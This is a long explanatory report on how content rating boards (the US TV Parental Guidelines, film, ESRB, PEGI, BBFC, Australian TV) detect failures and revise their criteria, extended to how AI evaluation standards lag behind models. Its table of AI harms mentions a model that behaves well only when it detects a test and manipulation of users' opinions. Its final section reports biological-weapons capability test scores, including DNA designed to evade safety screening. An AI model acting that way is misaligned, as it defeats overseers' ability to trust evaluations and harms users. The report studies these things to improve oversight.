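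The Act bars ratings based on political or religious content, as the notice acknowledges. This is a problem for supporters of a label, many of whom describe the content as "gender ideology" and object to it partly on religious grounds. The more they stress the ideology, the more a label looks like a rating of political content. The House Republicans' phrase "unwanted sexual content" fits the Act better, but it doesn't describe a bison character whose friends call it "they". Supporters could reply that a descriptor would record a theme without judging any political view. No court has decided this question for television ratings.

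These limits apply to the government. The industry could still add a descriptor voluntarily, so opponents worry about informal pressure. Markey points out that the FCC licenses broadcasters and reviews media mergers, so companies may treat its questions as instructions. He argues that such pressure violates the First Amendment. The industry gave way to political pressure in 1997, including from Markey, who wanted labels for sex and violence, which the Act mentions by name.

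### Where the inquiry stands

The reply period for the FCC's notice closed on June 22. The film and broadcasting trade associations defended the current system. So did Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, who said it was "working fine", according to Common Dreams. DNA's *Trump's FCC Wants Warning Labels on LGBTQ+ TV Shows* (2026) put opposition at 80% of public comments. Even if that count is right, people who write to a regulator are not a random sample of parents.

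On September 22, Carr answered the 68 Democrats, calling their position extreme and accusing them of wanting to keep parents "in the dark" (Hearn, 2026, *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content*). He also described a "sudden surge" in programmes secretly promoting gender ideology to young children. Insider's database suggests that LGBTQ+ characters were already numerous by 2021, but it doesn't show how many were transgender.

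Carr's letter appears to be the latest public step. As of early December 2026, the FCC had not announced a decision, and the industry had not added a descriptor.

### Alcohol and tobacco

Drinking and smoking have no descriptor either, and the written criteria for the six ratings don't mention them. A network can therefore follow the rules and give the same rating to a programme in which characters drink constantly and one in which nobody drinks. A parent who wants to block only the first can't do so with the V-chip.

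Researchers in Ohio examined how often alcohol and tobacco appeared per hour in boys' favourite television shows. Alcohol appeared more often in shows rated TV-14 than in those rated TV-MA, which is meant to be the stricter category. The estimates were very uncertain, so this is weak evidence that TV-14 shows contain more drinking, but it gives parents no reason to expect less drinking in TV-14 shows than in TV-MA shows. Alcohol is not a criterion for either rating, so this result could occur even if every show were rated correctly.

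Joy Gabrielli and colleagues also studied violence, sex and substance use in a 2016 paper in *Pediatrics*, and found that the ratings failed to distinguish between programmes on three of the four behaviours they examined. Courtney Leavitt found "numerous deficiencies" in the guidelines in a 2021 law review article on tobacco, including too little research into their accuracy, and argued that the Board should restructure them. Kniffin and colleagues cite both works as evidence against the ratings but request new content warnings only for LGBTQ+ themes and gender identity. The FCC's notice doesn't mention alcohol or tobacco.

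### Why filling a gap can be harder than finding it

The animators and the parents' advocates can both be right. Because no label exists, one studio is too cautious and cuts a same-sex couple for fear of complaints, while another keeps the couple and tells parents nothing. Evidence for one account, whether more programmes like *Muppet Babies* or more abandoned storylines, would therefore not disprove the other.

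Fixing one of these problems may make the other worse. The table compares the likely effects of three possible changes to the criteria.

| Change | Likely effect on studios | Likely effect on parents |
|---|---|---|
| State that a character's identity does not affect the rating | Writers can defend a scene by pointing to the rule | No new information |
| Add a descriptor but keep the age rating | Some may drop scenes to avoid the label, especially if its scope is vague | They learn about the theme and could block it |
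| Raise the age rating | Makers of preschool series have a strong reason to cut | They see a higher rating without the reason for it |

Alcohol would be easier to label. Researchers can count how often characters drink and study whether children who see more drinking are more likely to start. People could still argue about how much drinking should trigger a label, but most would agree on its purpose, and better measurements would help them choose a threshold.

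Research cannot settle whether a non-binary character is a character like any other or a moral subject that parents should introduce first. Software could find every non-binary character on television, surveys could measure how many parents would use a label, and researchers could check whether studios dropped such characters after the label appeared. Whoever writes the criteria would still have to decide how to treat these characters, and leaving the criteria unchanged also has consequences for studios and parents.

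## Can complaints show that a rating standard has stopped working?

Complaints can expose some faults in a rating standard, but research on television suggests a standard can fail badly while hardly anyone complains. In the year to September 2025, the Monitoring Board received 11 comments from the public about TV ratings. The television industry treats such low numbers as evidence that the ratings are accurate, but they could also be low because parents don't notice wrong ratings or don't know where to report them.

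### Fire alarms and police patrols

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared complaints with inspections in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper on how Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work for violations, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge the agency's decisions, and it steps in when they do.

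Many scholars thought that Congress neglected oversight because it carried out few patrols. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that politicians had good reasons to prefer alarms. On patrol, legislators spend much of their time on decisions that have harmed nobody, and because they examine only a sample, they can miss the harmful ones. With an alarm, the people affected do the searching and bear much of the cost. Complaints also help when a law is vague, because a real case lets legislators spell out what they meant. McCubbins and Schwartz accepted that alarms arguably favour individuals and organised groups over the wider public.

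Television networks and streaming services rate thousands of hours of programmes every day, far more than any panel could watch. Parents can complain about material that the criteria leave out and a spot check would miss, as many did in 1997.

However, complaints can only show that a standard has stopped working if the people affected can tell that something has gone wrong and have a reason to report it. A company knows when it has lost a licence, but a parent may never find out that their child watched a violent programme in another room.

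### The Board's numbers

The Monitoring Board has always taken complaints. Since 2020 it has also run spot checks, as the FCC had suggested, so it can look for problems without waiting for a complaint.

The TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board receives few complaints about ratings. The Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA told the FCC in 2019 that the Board had received no more than 47 a year on average in the decade to 2018. In 2018 it received 26. When the TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board (2026) announced the latest figure of 11, it described a continuing downward trend. But the Board's total correspondence has also fallen, from 327 pieces in 2023 (TV Parental Guidelines Monitoring Board, 2024) to 170 in the latest year, so the fall in complaints may have little to do with the ratings.

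The FCC's April notice (2026) gives two versions of the latest figures, citing the Board's 2025 annual report for both. One passage lists 11 relevant items of correspondence, four of them about streaming, and two ratings that needed changing after spot checks. Another lists 12 items, six of them about streaming, and three changes. The Board's press release also gives 11 items, and Kniffin and colleagues, in their filing for the Ethics and Public Policy Center, quote the annual report as recording "just two instances requiring rating changes", so the correct figures are 11 items and two changes.

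Even the figure of 11 depends on how the Board classifies the letters it receives. Most concern general content, casting, advertisements or scheduling, according to the Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA. A parent who objects to a theme that no descriptor covers might well complain about the programme without mentioning its rating. The Board could then count the letter as general content, even though the parent had found a gap in the descriptors.

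The trade associations also told the FCC that the Board reviews a rating when complaints about it are "widespread and verifiable". The 26 complaints in 2018 concerned 20 programmes, so no programme can have received more than seven, and hardly any rating could qualify for review at that volume.

Parents also had fewer ways to complain in 2018. Eggerton's *TV Content Ratings Board Reconnects Phone* reports that the Board had been without a telephone line since 2017, which the associations attributed to "lack of use". Viewers could still write or email. The associations then presented the low number of complaints that year as a sign that the ratings worked.

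When the FCC asked for comments in 2019, it received nearly 1,800, about 70 times the number of complaints the Board received in all of 2018. Broadcasting & Cable reported that virtually all the commenters were dissatisfied with some aspect of the ratings, the Board or the programmes. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the FCC had invited comments on a broader subject and advocacy groups were paying attention, but many people were unhappy and had not told the Board.

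The spot checks should be more informative than complaints because they don't depend on anyone objecting first. The review groups pick titles at random from early-morning children's programmes, daytime shows, prime time and late-night adult programmes. They have found about two ratings or descriptors a year that needed changing. The trade associations see this as a sign of consistency.

But Kniffin and colleagues point out that the Board doesn't disclose how many programmes the groups check. Two errors would be an error rate of 10% among 20 programmes, but 0.5% among 400. Kniffin and colleagues also ask what the Board means by a "discrepancy". It could mean that a rating does not match the programme, or that two networks have rated similar programmes differently. If the groups mainly compare networks with one another, they could miss a change that all the networks have made together.

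### What researchers found by watching the programmes

In 1998, Dale Kunkel, a communication researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led a study that did not depend on complaints. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation that issued no ratings of its own, commissioned it. The university announced the results that September in *Study: V-Chip Content Ratings Absent from Most Programs* (Kurosaka, 1998), almost a year after the descriptors came into use.

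Kunkel's team examined more than 1,000 hours of programmes on 11 channels, chosen to represent network and independent broadcast stations, as well as basic and premium cable. The team also coded the intensity and context of any violence, sex or adult language, because counting violent acts alone would have given a slapstick fall the same weight as a murder. According to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Rating the TV Ratings*, they then judged the ratings against the industry's own guidelines. The results therefore don't depend on the researchers having stricter tastes than the networks.

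Most programmes with sex, violence or adult language did not carry the matching descriptor:

| Content | Programmes with this content that lacked the descriptor | Average amount in the unlabelled programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour | 92% lacked an S | 2 scenes of moderate sexual behaviour |
| Violence | 79% lacked a V | 5 scenes of moderate violence |
| Sexual dialogue | 83% lacked a D | 3.9 scenes of substantial sexual dialogue |
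| Adult language | 91% lacked an L | 4.8 scenes with adult language |
| Violence in children's programmes | 81% lacked an FV | Not reported |

The age ratings did better and generally reflected what was in the programmes. This seems to conflict with Joanne Cantor's finding, six months earlier, that the age rating on most programmes was unrelated to whether they contained violence. The two researchers may have measured different things. Kunkel's team graded how intense the violence was, so the age ratings could match those grades fairly well and still fail to separate programmes with some violence from those with none.

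Some letters were missing because NBC had refused to use descriptors at all. The criteria also allow some omissions, since V starts only at TV-PG, and FV is for children's programmes with more intense fantasy violence than others rated TV-Y7. The researchers blamed a mixture of industry policies, NBC's decision and the design of the system. The percentages therefore show how often a parent who relied on descriptors would have received no warning, not how often networks broke the rules. To the extent that the design was at fault, the industry would have had to change the criteria, because correcting individual ratings would not have helped.

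Later content analyses have also found problems, but none repeats Kunkel's measurements. According to The Boston Pilot's *Study cites 'content creep' in making TV ratings unreliable*, the Parents Television Council's *A Decade of Deceit* (October 2018) argued that programmes contained more offensive material than similarly rated programmes had a decade or more earlier, which it called "content creep". The 2016 study by Joy Gabrielli and colleagues, which also found fault with the ratings, is better evidence because it did not come from a campaign group. Neither study shows whether descriptors are still missing as often as in 1998, and networks may have improved a great deal since then.

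Content creep would be especially hard to detect through complaints. A parent who starts using TV-PG this year has no reason to know what it allowed ten years ago. To measure the change, someone has to keep old programmes and apply the same coding rules to old and new ones.

### What surveys of parents can show

Surveys can reach parents who don't complain, because the researcher contacts them. In April 1998, Princeton Survey Research Associates telephoned a random national sample of 1,358 parents of children aged 2 to 17. Among those who used the ratings, 71% called them "reasonably accurate", according to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents, Children and the Television Ratings System* (1998). Half had disagreed with a rating at some point. Only 12% would have known whom to complain to.

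Most parents who used the ratings were fairly satisfied with them in the same year that Kunkel found most of the relevant descriptors missing. They may have been thinking of the age ratings, which were more reliable. They would also have had trouble noticing the missing descriptors. Only 2% of all parents knew what D stood for, and 7% could explain FV. Television sets with a V-chip were not yet on sale, so no parent had seen one fail to block an unlabelled programme.

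The Monitoring Board pays for its own surveys. The figure of 96% satisfaction with accuracy comes from an online survey of 1,062 parents that Hart Research ran for the Board in September 2024. Kniffin and colleagues call this figure "simply not credible", partly because the Board doesn't explain how Hart chose the sample. That is a fair objection to how the Board reported the survey, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

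Critics of the ratings also commission polls. Concerned Women for America's *New CWA Poll Finds Majority of Parents Want TV Programs to Disclose* (2026) reported that most parents wanted ratings to warn them about sensitive themes. The group campaigns for "Biblical values" in public policy. Both results could be correct, since a parent can think the present ratings are accurate and still want them to disclose more. A sponsor can influence the headline just by choosing which question to ask.

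A question about general satisfaction is also a poor way to find errors, because people can reasonably be satisfied with ratings overall even if some seem wrong. In the Board's 2016 survey, 35% of parents recalled a programme that they thought might have the wrong rating, but 91% of those parents were still satisfied with the accuracy of ratings in general.

Questions about understanding have a similar problem. In 2024, 91% of parents said they understood the ratings. In the 1998 survey, among parents who had heard of the ratings, 87% said they understood them very or somewhat well, but 46% could define no more than five of the eleven symbols when tested. Parents may have overstated their understanding just as much in 2024.

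The Board's own research also provides some of the best evidence that people don't report errors. In its 2018 survey, 14% of parents, or about 140 of the 1,018 sampled, said they had frequently seen inaccurate ratings. That year, the Board received 26 complaints from the entire country. Some of those parents may have been wrong about the ratings, but almost none of them can have told the Board about the problem they thought they had seen.

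### Why failures go unreported

Before a wrong rating becomes a complaint, a parent has to notice it, know whom to tell and think it worth the trouble.

Many parents don't complete the first step. In 1998, two-thirds of parents who used the ratings had at some point wanted to see one on screen and missed it. Almost a third of all parents were in the room only sometimes or less often when their child watched television.

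Parents who do notice may not know that the Board exists. In the 1998 Kaiser survey, only 26% of parents knew that the industry rated its own programmes, and another 26% thought that an independent board did. The Parents Television Council's *PTC Urges FCC to Modernize TV Content Ratings System and Its Oversight* describes parents who had never heard of the Board and didn't realise that it was up to them to complain. The council has an interest in making this point, but the Kaiser survey supports it. The trade associations' 2026 filing reports how many parents know about the ratings, but not how many know about the Board.

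Parents may also think complaining is pointless, because the child has already watched the programme and the Board usually forwards the letter to the network that chose the rating. Kniffin and colleagues suggest that some parents expect an industry-dominated board to ignore them.

Suppose that 10,000 parents rely on a wrong rating in one year. Half of them notice, 12% of those know whom to tell, and one in 20 of those complains, which produces 30 complaints. The next year, twice as many parents rely on a wrong rating, but the Board is harder to find and only 3% of those who notice know whom to tell. If the other rates stay the same, complaints fall to 15. The 12% comes from the Kaiser survey, and the other starting numbers are invented.

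| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who rely on a wrong rating | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Those who notice | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Those who also know whom to tell | 600 | 300 |
| Those who complain | 30 | 15 |

The ratings have become twice as harmful, but complaints have halved. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the ratings were improving. The Board can't correct for this unless it knows the percentages at each step, which would take a survey.

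The count can also be too high. In December 2004, the trade magazine Mediaweek reported an FCC estimate that the Parents Television Council had filed 99.8% of the indecency complaints the agency received in 2003. Those complaints were about broadcasts, not ratings, but a group could also organise complaints to the Monitoring Board. If 1,000 members emailed about one programme at the group's request, they would far outnumber the 15 complaints in the example, even if none of them had watched it. They might still be right about the programme, but the number of emails would mostly reflect how well the group had organised them.

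The Board would learn more from complaints if it treated each one as a reason to look at a programme. It would need random checks to estimate how common errors are, because no number of complaints can provide that estimate. If reviewers picked 100 programmes at random and found 20 wrong ratings, the true error rate would probably be between about 12% and 28%.

### Which AI harms could a user report?

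Some harms from AI systems are easier to notice than a missing descriptor. A user can see that a chatbot has been abusive, refused a harmless request or got a familiar fact wrong, and usually knows which company makes the chatbot. Complaints about these faults take little effort and are useful, much as McCubbins and Schwartz argued.

Other harms are harder to recognise, and some leave nobody in a position to complain:

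| Harm | Could a user notice and report it? |
|---|---|
| Abuse, needless refusals or obvious errors | Yes |
| Plausible but wrong medical advice | Perhaps later, if a doctor corrects it or the user becomes ill |
| Manipulation of a user's opinions | Often not, since it works best on people who don't notice it |
| Bias against one group of job applicants | Rarely, because each applicant sees only one decision |
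| Help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | The user would notice but wanted the help, and the victims may not know that AI was involved |
| A dangerous capability that nobody has used yet | No |
| A model that behaves well only when it detects a test | Not from ordinary use, in which nobody sees the test results |
| Dangerous behaviour inside the company before release | No, because the model has no public users yet |

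Safety frameworks deal mainly with the harms in the lower half of this table. OpenAI ran tests and consulted experts before concluding that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Complaints would have come only after an attack had happened and someone had traced it to the model.

AI users are even less able than television viewers to spot a fault in the evaluation standard. A parent can compare a programme with the published criteria, but someone using a chatbot can't tell whether the developer's biology test was too easy or its threshold too high. Incident reports can still alert developers to harms they hadn't thought to test for. But someone with access to the model and the results has to check whether the tests still work before anyone complains.

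## Do other rating boards also wait for complaints?

Most other rating boards also wait for complaints. The boards for American films and for American and European video games have mostly changed their criteria after a public row or under political pressure, and South Korea created a new game board because of a scandal. Britain's film board and Australia's commercial television networks instead review their criteria on a schedule. These reviews have relaxed some rules and tightened others.

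### American films

Film ratings are the closest comparison, because Jack Valenti introduced them in 1968 and later led the group that wrote the television ratings. Studios submit their films to a board rather than rating them themselves. The studios' and theatre owners' trade associations jointly issue the board's rules, the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020).

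The first film ratings were G, M, R and X. M stood for "mature", but parents couldn't tell whether children could see an M film. The studios' association, then called the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), changed M to GP, which was not much clearer, and then to PG in 1972, according to Washingtonian's *How Movie Ratings Were Born in DC* (2018). In 1990 it replaced X with NC-17 because people had come to associate X with pornography, and the stigma hurt serious films for adults. Both changes improved a rating's name but left the rule behind it much the same.

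The biggest change came in 1984. *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* opened in May with a PG rating, and many parents objected because it shows a human sacrifice in which the victim's heart is pulled out. According to Mental Floss, the director, Steven Spielberg, phoned Valenti to suggest a rating between PG and R. The MPAA introduced PG-13 on July 1, about six weeks after the film opened.

The underlying problem was that PG gave the same advice for everyone under 17, whether they were 8 or 15. *Raiders of the Lost Ark* (1981) and *Poltergeist* (1982) had already caused similar arguments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Movie ratings system jolted by 'Indiana Jones'*, published three days before the change. The newspaper called Valenti's opposition to change "legendary" and noted that polls had found many filmgoers happy with the existing ratings. The MPAA added PG-13 anyway,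 but it only warned parents, whereas the version under discussion that June would have kept out children under 13 unless an adult came with them.

People were already suggesting that film ratings include letters such as L for language and S for sex. The MPAA never added letters, but it began publishing short explanations for R ratings in 1990 and announced in July 1992 that it would do the same for PG and PG-13, according to the MPAA's digital archive. By the time Valenti's group proposed age-only television ratings in 1996, his film board had been giving parents reasons for its ratings for several years.

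The MPAA took longer to respond to smoking. Harvard School of Public Health researchers found that 79% of the films in their database included some depiction related to smoking, but that the MPAA had not given smoking as a reason for any of the ratings (Harvard Gazette, *Study finds 'ratings creep'*, 2004). The MPAA considered only illegal smoking by teenagers until May 2007, when it made smoking in general a factor (MPAA, *The Evolution of the Film Rating System*). It refused to give films with smoking an automatic R.

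Health groups and senators called this inadequate. The Harvard school advising the association had warned months earlier that merely labelling films for tobacco would be like cigarette makers cynically printing health warnings on their packets, according to UCSF Smokefree Media, a University of California, San Francisco project on smoking in films. Like the television industry in 1997, the MPAA had changed its criteria without adopting the remedy its critics wanted.

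### American video games

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) was created in response to a threat much like the one that produced the television ratings. In December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent video games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission if the video game industry did not produce its own system. The industry set up the ESRB in 1994, and its trade association still owns it.

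The ESRB's main test since then has been the loot box, a package that a player buys without knowing what is inside. By late 2017, critics wanted the board to apply its gambling rules to games with loot boxes. It refused, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Loot boxes aren't gambling*.

On February 14, 2018, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the board about the issue. Thirteen days later, the board replied that it was creating an "In-Game Purchases" label for games sold in shops (ESRB, 2018). It had probably begun work before the letter, because it had introduced similar notices for mobile games in 2013 and surveyed parents every year. Hassan's letter may have affected the label's timing more than its content.

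The label didn't satisfy the critics, because it covered extra levels and subscriptions as well as loot boxes. The ESRB defended this choice by citing its research, which found that few parents knew what a loot box was and that, once told, they worried mainly that a child could spend money. In April 2020, however, it added a separate label, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". ESRB's *Introducing a New Interactive Element* (2020) attributed the change to requests from players and enthusiasts, "not necessarily parents". Those who complained understood the product better than most parents did, and they drew attention to the random items, which the board had little reason to label separately based on its surveys.

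Neither label affects a game's age rating. In March 2026, the board said it would not follow its European counterpart because it "could be confusing" if features other than content influenced age ratings, Kotaku reported.

### European video games

Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), which has rated games in Europe since 2003, at first took a similar position, telling GamesIndustry.biz that rules on loot boxes were a matter for gambling regulators. It announced a notice for in-game purchases in August 2018 and added one for random items in April 2020, the same month the ESRB did. Fewer than 20% of the games PEGI licensed in 2019 carried the purchase notice, according to Reed Smith's *ESRB and PEGI introduce loot box warnings* (2020).

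PEGI went much further on March 12, 2026, when it announced that such features would count towards the age rating itself. The rules took effect on June 1 for newly submitted games. PEGI (2026) lists four kinds of risk, and the law firm Bird & Bird gives some of the resulting ages:

- **In-game purchases:** A game with offers limited by time or quantity gets at least a 12, or a 7 if spending is off until a parent turns it on. A game gets an 18 if playing it requires tradable blockchain tokens.
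- **Paid random items:** These include loot boxes, card packs and keys that unlock a random prize.
- **Play-by-appointment:** The game rewards players for returning every day, or takes something away if they don't.
- **Online safety:** The game lets players communicate without restrictions.

PEGI also planned to start reclassifying some existing games on October 1. Otherwise, a child could have kept playing an old game under a rating that the board would no longer give it. Mobile app stores alone carry several hundred thousand games, and developers continually update many of them.

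PEGI said it made the change because parents and governments had begun to worry about how long children played, with whom and how much it cost. Brandstätter (2026), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, called it the board's most significant reform since its creation and pointed to growing political scrutiny in the EU and UK. PEGI added loot boxes to its age criteria more than eight years after they became controversial.

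Game makers complain too, usually because they think a rating is too high. In February 2025, PEGI lowered the ratings of *Balatro*, a poker-themed card game, and *Luck Be a Landlord* from 18 after appeals. It then promised more detailed criteria to distinguish fantastical gambling from realistic casino games. When Reed Smith reviewed the 2026 changes, it found no sign that PEGI had published those criteria.

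### South Korea's new board

A scandal led South Korea to replace its game rating body. The Korea Media Rating Board, which rated games and most other entertainment, had approved *Sea Story*, an arcade gambling game. In 2006 this approval led to allegations of misconduct, and the prime minister apologised in August. The government created the Game Rating Board that year and made it the country's only game rating body.

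This was mainly a change of procedure, since it replaced the people who applied the criteria. It also shows that boards that aren't run by industry react to scandals too. The new board, now the Game Rating and Administration Committee, is a government body. In October 2022 critics accused it of raising games' age ratings without a legitimate basis, and a member of parliament called for an audit.

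The table below measures each delay from an early known sign of the problem, so the real delays may be longer.

| Board | Change | Date | Trigger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US films | M becomes GP, then PG | By 1972 | Confusion about the name | Up to 4 years |
| US films | PG-13 | July 1984 | Parents' anger at *Temple of Doom* | 6 weeks after that film, 3 years after *Raiders* |
| US films | Short explanations of ratings | 1990 and 1992 | Not stated | At least 6 years |
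| US films | X becomes NC-17 | 1990 | Stigma attached to X | Unclear |
| US films | Smoking becomes a factor | May 2007 | Pressure over smoking in films | About 3 years after the Harvard finding |
| ESRB | In-Game Purchases label for games in shops | February 2018 | Loot box dispute and a senator's letter | 13 days after the letter |
| ESRB | Random items label | April 2020 | Requests from players | 2 years after the first label |
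| PEGI | Notice for in-game purchases | August 2018 | Probably the loot box dispute | Under a year |
| PEGI | Notice for random items | April 2020 | Probably the loot box dispute | Over 2 years |
| PEGI | Purchases and other risks affect age ratings | June 2026 | Political scrutiny and parents' concerns | Over 8 years |
| South Korea | New game board | 2006 | *Sea Story* scandal | Months |

The game boards added labels fairly quickly, but PEGI took far longer to start raising age ratings over the same concerns, and the ESRB still hasn't done so. Unlike a label, a higher age rating can stop some children from buying a game, so the publisher can lose customers.

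### Ratings creep

A board's standard can also change while its written criteria stay the same. In ratings creep, raters become more lenient, so a PG-13 film comes to contain what an R film once did. Suppose raters compare each film with the previous year's films and accept 3% more violence each year. After 11 years they would accept about 38% more, although nobody had decided to relax the rules. Vague words in the criteria, such as "intense", allow this drift.

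Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota tested for it in the Harvard study that found so much smoking. They collected the MPAA's ratings for 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003. They then compared these with descriptions of each film's content from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!, two review services independent of the MPAA, and checked whether films with the same rating had changed over time. They found significant increases in:

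- violence in films rated PG and PG-13;
- sexual content in films rated PG, PG-13 and R;
- profanity in films rated PG-13 and R.

The study also confirmed that the MPAA's explanations left out some content. They mentioned alcohol or drugs for 18% of films, but 93% of films showed alcohol, tobacco or drugs, including 26 of the 51 films rated G.

A rising average doesn't prove that raters became more lenient, because PG-13 films could have become more violent while staying below the same upper limit. *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* offers better evidence. It measured the explicitness of sex and violence in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 and found that violent films which would once have received an R increasingly received a PG-13, but found no such shift for sex. The case for creep is strongest for violence, since the two studies agree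 there.

Valenti called the Harvard study "deeply flawed" and, according to The Harvard Crimson, asked whether society still had the same "acceptability bar" as 15 years earlier. A more lenient PG-13 might be correct if a rating should reflect what parents accept today, but it is misleading if a rating should describe a fixed amount of violence. Valenti's defence depends on parents having become more tolerant of violence. A board can't learn that from content analysis, so it has to ask parents, preferably about particular scenes.

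### The British board's consultations

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), an independent, not-for-profit body, consults the public on its guidelines every four to five years. Its latest guidelines came into force in May 2024, after research with 12,000 people in 2023. According to the BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences*, researchers ran an online survey, focus groups and film screenings. They used 33 full-length films, 28 trailers and 151 clips, so participants could react to specific material instead of judging the ratings in general.

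The board tightened some criteria and loosened others. (A 12A film admits children under 12 only with an adult.)

| Stricter in 2024 | More lenient in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Particularly intense violence may need a higher rating at any age | Cannabis misuse at 12A, if not detailed, glamorised or frequent |
| Sex scenes on the border between 12A and 15 are more likely to get a 15 | Solvent misuse |
| Sexual or misogynistic insults may need a higher rating | Some sex references on the border between 15 and 18 |
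| | Trailers, including isolated strong language at 12A |

The BBFC found out that people considered its policy on solvent misuse too cautious because it asked them, and expert advice supported the change. Parents seem unlikely to campaign for a softer line on that subject. The results on violence also bear on Valenti's argument. British audiences had become more concerned about violence since 2019, so a board that assumed steadily growing tolerance would have been wrong, at least in Britain.

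In the Good Governance Institute's *Changing with the times*, the board described the changes as "relatively minimal". This could mean either that the exercise achieves little or that regular reviews leave less to correct each time.

Public controversies still influence what the BBFC looks at. Before the 2014 guidelines, it consulted more than 10,000 people, who were worried about the sexualisation of girls, music videos and easy access to online pornography. According to the legal scholar Tony Prosser, the resulting guidelines gave more weight to a film's theme and tone. Wiggin's *British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) publishes new Classification Guidelines* reports that people expressed more anxiety about "real world" scenarios in the next review.

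The consultation also lets the board check how widely people share a complaint. *The Woman in Black*, a ghost story rated 12A, had drawn more complaints than any other film in the four years before the 2014 review. When researchers asked viewers about it, 89% supported the rating and 11% wanted a higher one (BBFC, 2014). Arguments about the film may have contributed to the new emphasis on tone, but the complaints alone would have misrepresented public opinion.

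The British system has sometimes been slower. The BBFC saw *Temple of Doom* in April 1984, before its release, and its examiners judged the sacrifice scene too horrific for a PG. The distributor cut the film to get that rating, according to BBFC's *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*. The examiners had caught the problem before any parent could complain, but the cuts fixed only that film. Britain did not introduce a 12 rating until 1989, five years after the Americans added PG-13.

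### Australia's television code

As in the United States, staff at each of Australia's commercial networks classify its programmes, and the networks' trade body, Free TV Australia, writes the code of practice. But the code is due for review every three years, and the networks have to register it with the Australian Communications and Media Authority, a government regulator. A viewer who is unhappy with a network's answer to a complaint can take the complaint to the authority, which can investigate.

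The code changed substantially in December 2015. Networks could show PG programmes at any time of day, and could start M and MA 15+ programmes an hour earlier, at 7:30 pm and 8:30 pm. The new code also abolished AV 15+, a separate category for very violent programmes, and moved strong violence into MA 15+. Most of these changes affected when programmes could air rather than the criteria for rating them.

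The changes seem to have followed the shift to online viewing rather than a scandal. They also suited the networks, which gained more hours for adult programmes. A fixed review date gives an industry a regular chance to ask for looser rules, so updating criteria does not necessarily make them stricter.

### What separates the two groups

Money doesn't explain the difference. Film companies pay fees to the BBFC, just as they do to the American film board.

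Ownership better matches which boards wait for complaints, though there are exceptions. Trade associations back the American film and game boards, while the BBFC is independent. But Australia's networks write their own code and still review it on a timetable, and South Korea's government acted only after a scandal.

The legal arrangements probably matter in Australia, because the networks answer to a regulator that registers their code. The BBFC also has a partly official role, which Prosser describes as both self-regulatory and co-regulatory. But the BBFC says it has a review cycle because it needs to keep up with public expectations, and its chief executive says its effectiveness depends entirely on trust. South Korea's experience suggests that legal powers don't guarantee regular reviews.

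The ESRB and the American television board also survey parents, so regular research alone is not enough to get the rules reconsidered. The BBFC's research tests the criteria against actual scenes and leads to new guidelines. Australia's code also comes up for review whether or not anyone has complained. Britain and Australia both require the rules to be reconsidered at regular intervals, so the rules stay the same only if the board decides to keep them.

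Seven cases, including American television, are too few to separate the effects of ownership, law and consultation, especially since only two have a review timetable and some of the cases overlap. Valenti shaped both the American film and television ratings, and the ESRB and PEGI were reacting to the same loot boxes. But the comparison shows that American television's pattern is common among rating boards, and the Australian code shows that an industry can write its own criteria and still review them on a timetable.

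## How far do AI evaluation standards lag behind the models in use?

AI tests can go out of date in little more than a year, while formal standards bodies usually take about three years to write a standard. The television criteria are almost 30 years old, but a fist fight on screen has changed little since 1997. AI models gain new abilities every few months, so even a recent standard can lag behind them.

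An evaluation standard can fall behind in four ways:

- A test becomes too easy, so every new model gets a high score.
- The list of dangers leaves something out.
- A threshold no longer marks the point where a model becomes dangerous.
- The results no longer predict how a model behaves when people use it.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test for a dangerous ability is most informative when a model fails it. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses probably can't guide a novice through growing one. A high score is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because knowing the answers is only part of making a weapon. Once every new model scores highly, developers can no longer use the test to rule the danger out.

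Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reached this point with some of its tests. Like other developers, it publishes a system card with each new model to report how it tested the model and what it found. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, covers three automated tests of skills relevant to known biological weapons. For each test, Anthropic has set a score that it treats as notable.

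| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | All 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |

The model exceeded the notable score on the first two tests. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model had crossed its first biological and chemical threshold, which covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it and applies the matching safeguards, so the weakness of the tests does little harm at this threshold.

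The second threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, relying partly on experts who worked with the model and rated how much it helped. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero on a scale of zero to four. A panel this small and divided would struggle to detect a modest improvement from one model to the next.

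The virology questions have a similar problem, even though a score of 0.58 leaves enough room for improvement that the test could in principle still tell models apart. When Anthropic updated the test to suit newer models, two earlier models swapped ranks. Claude Opus 5 went from leading Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 to trailing it by 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

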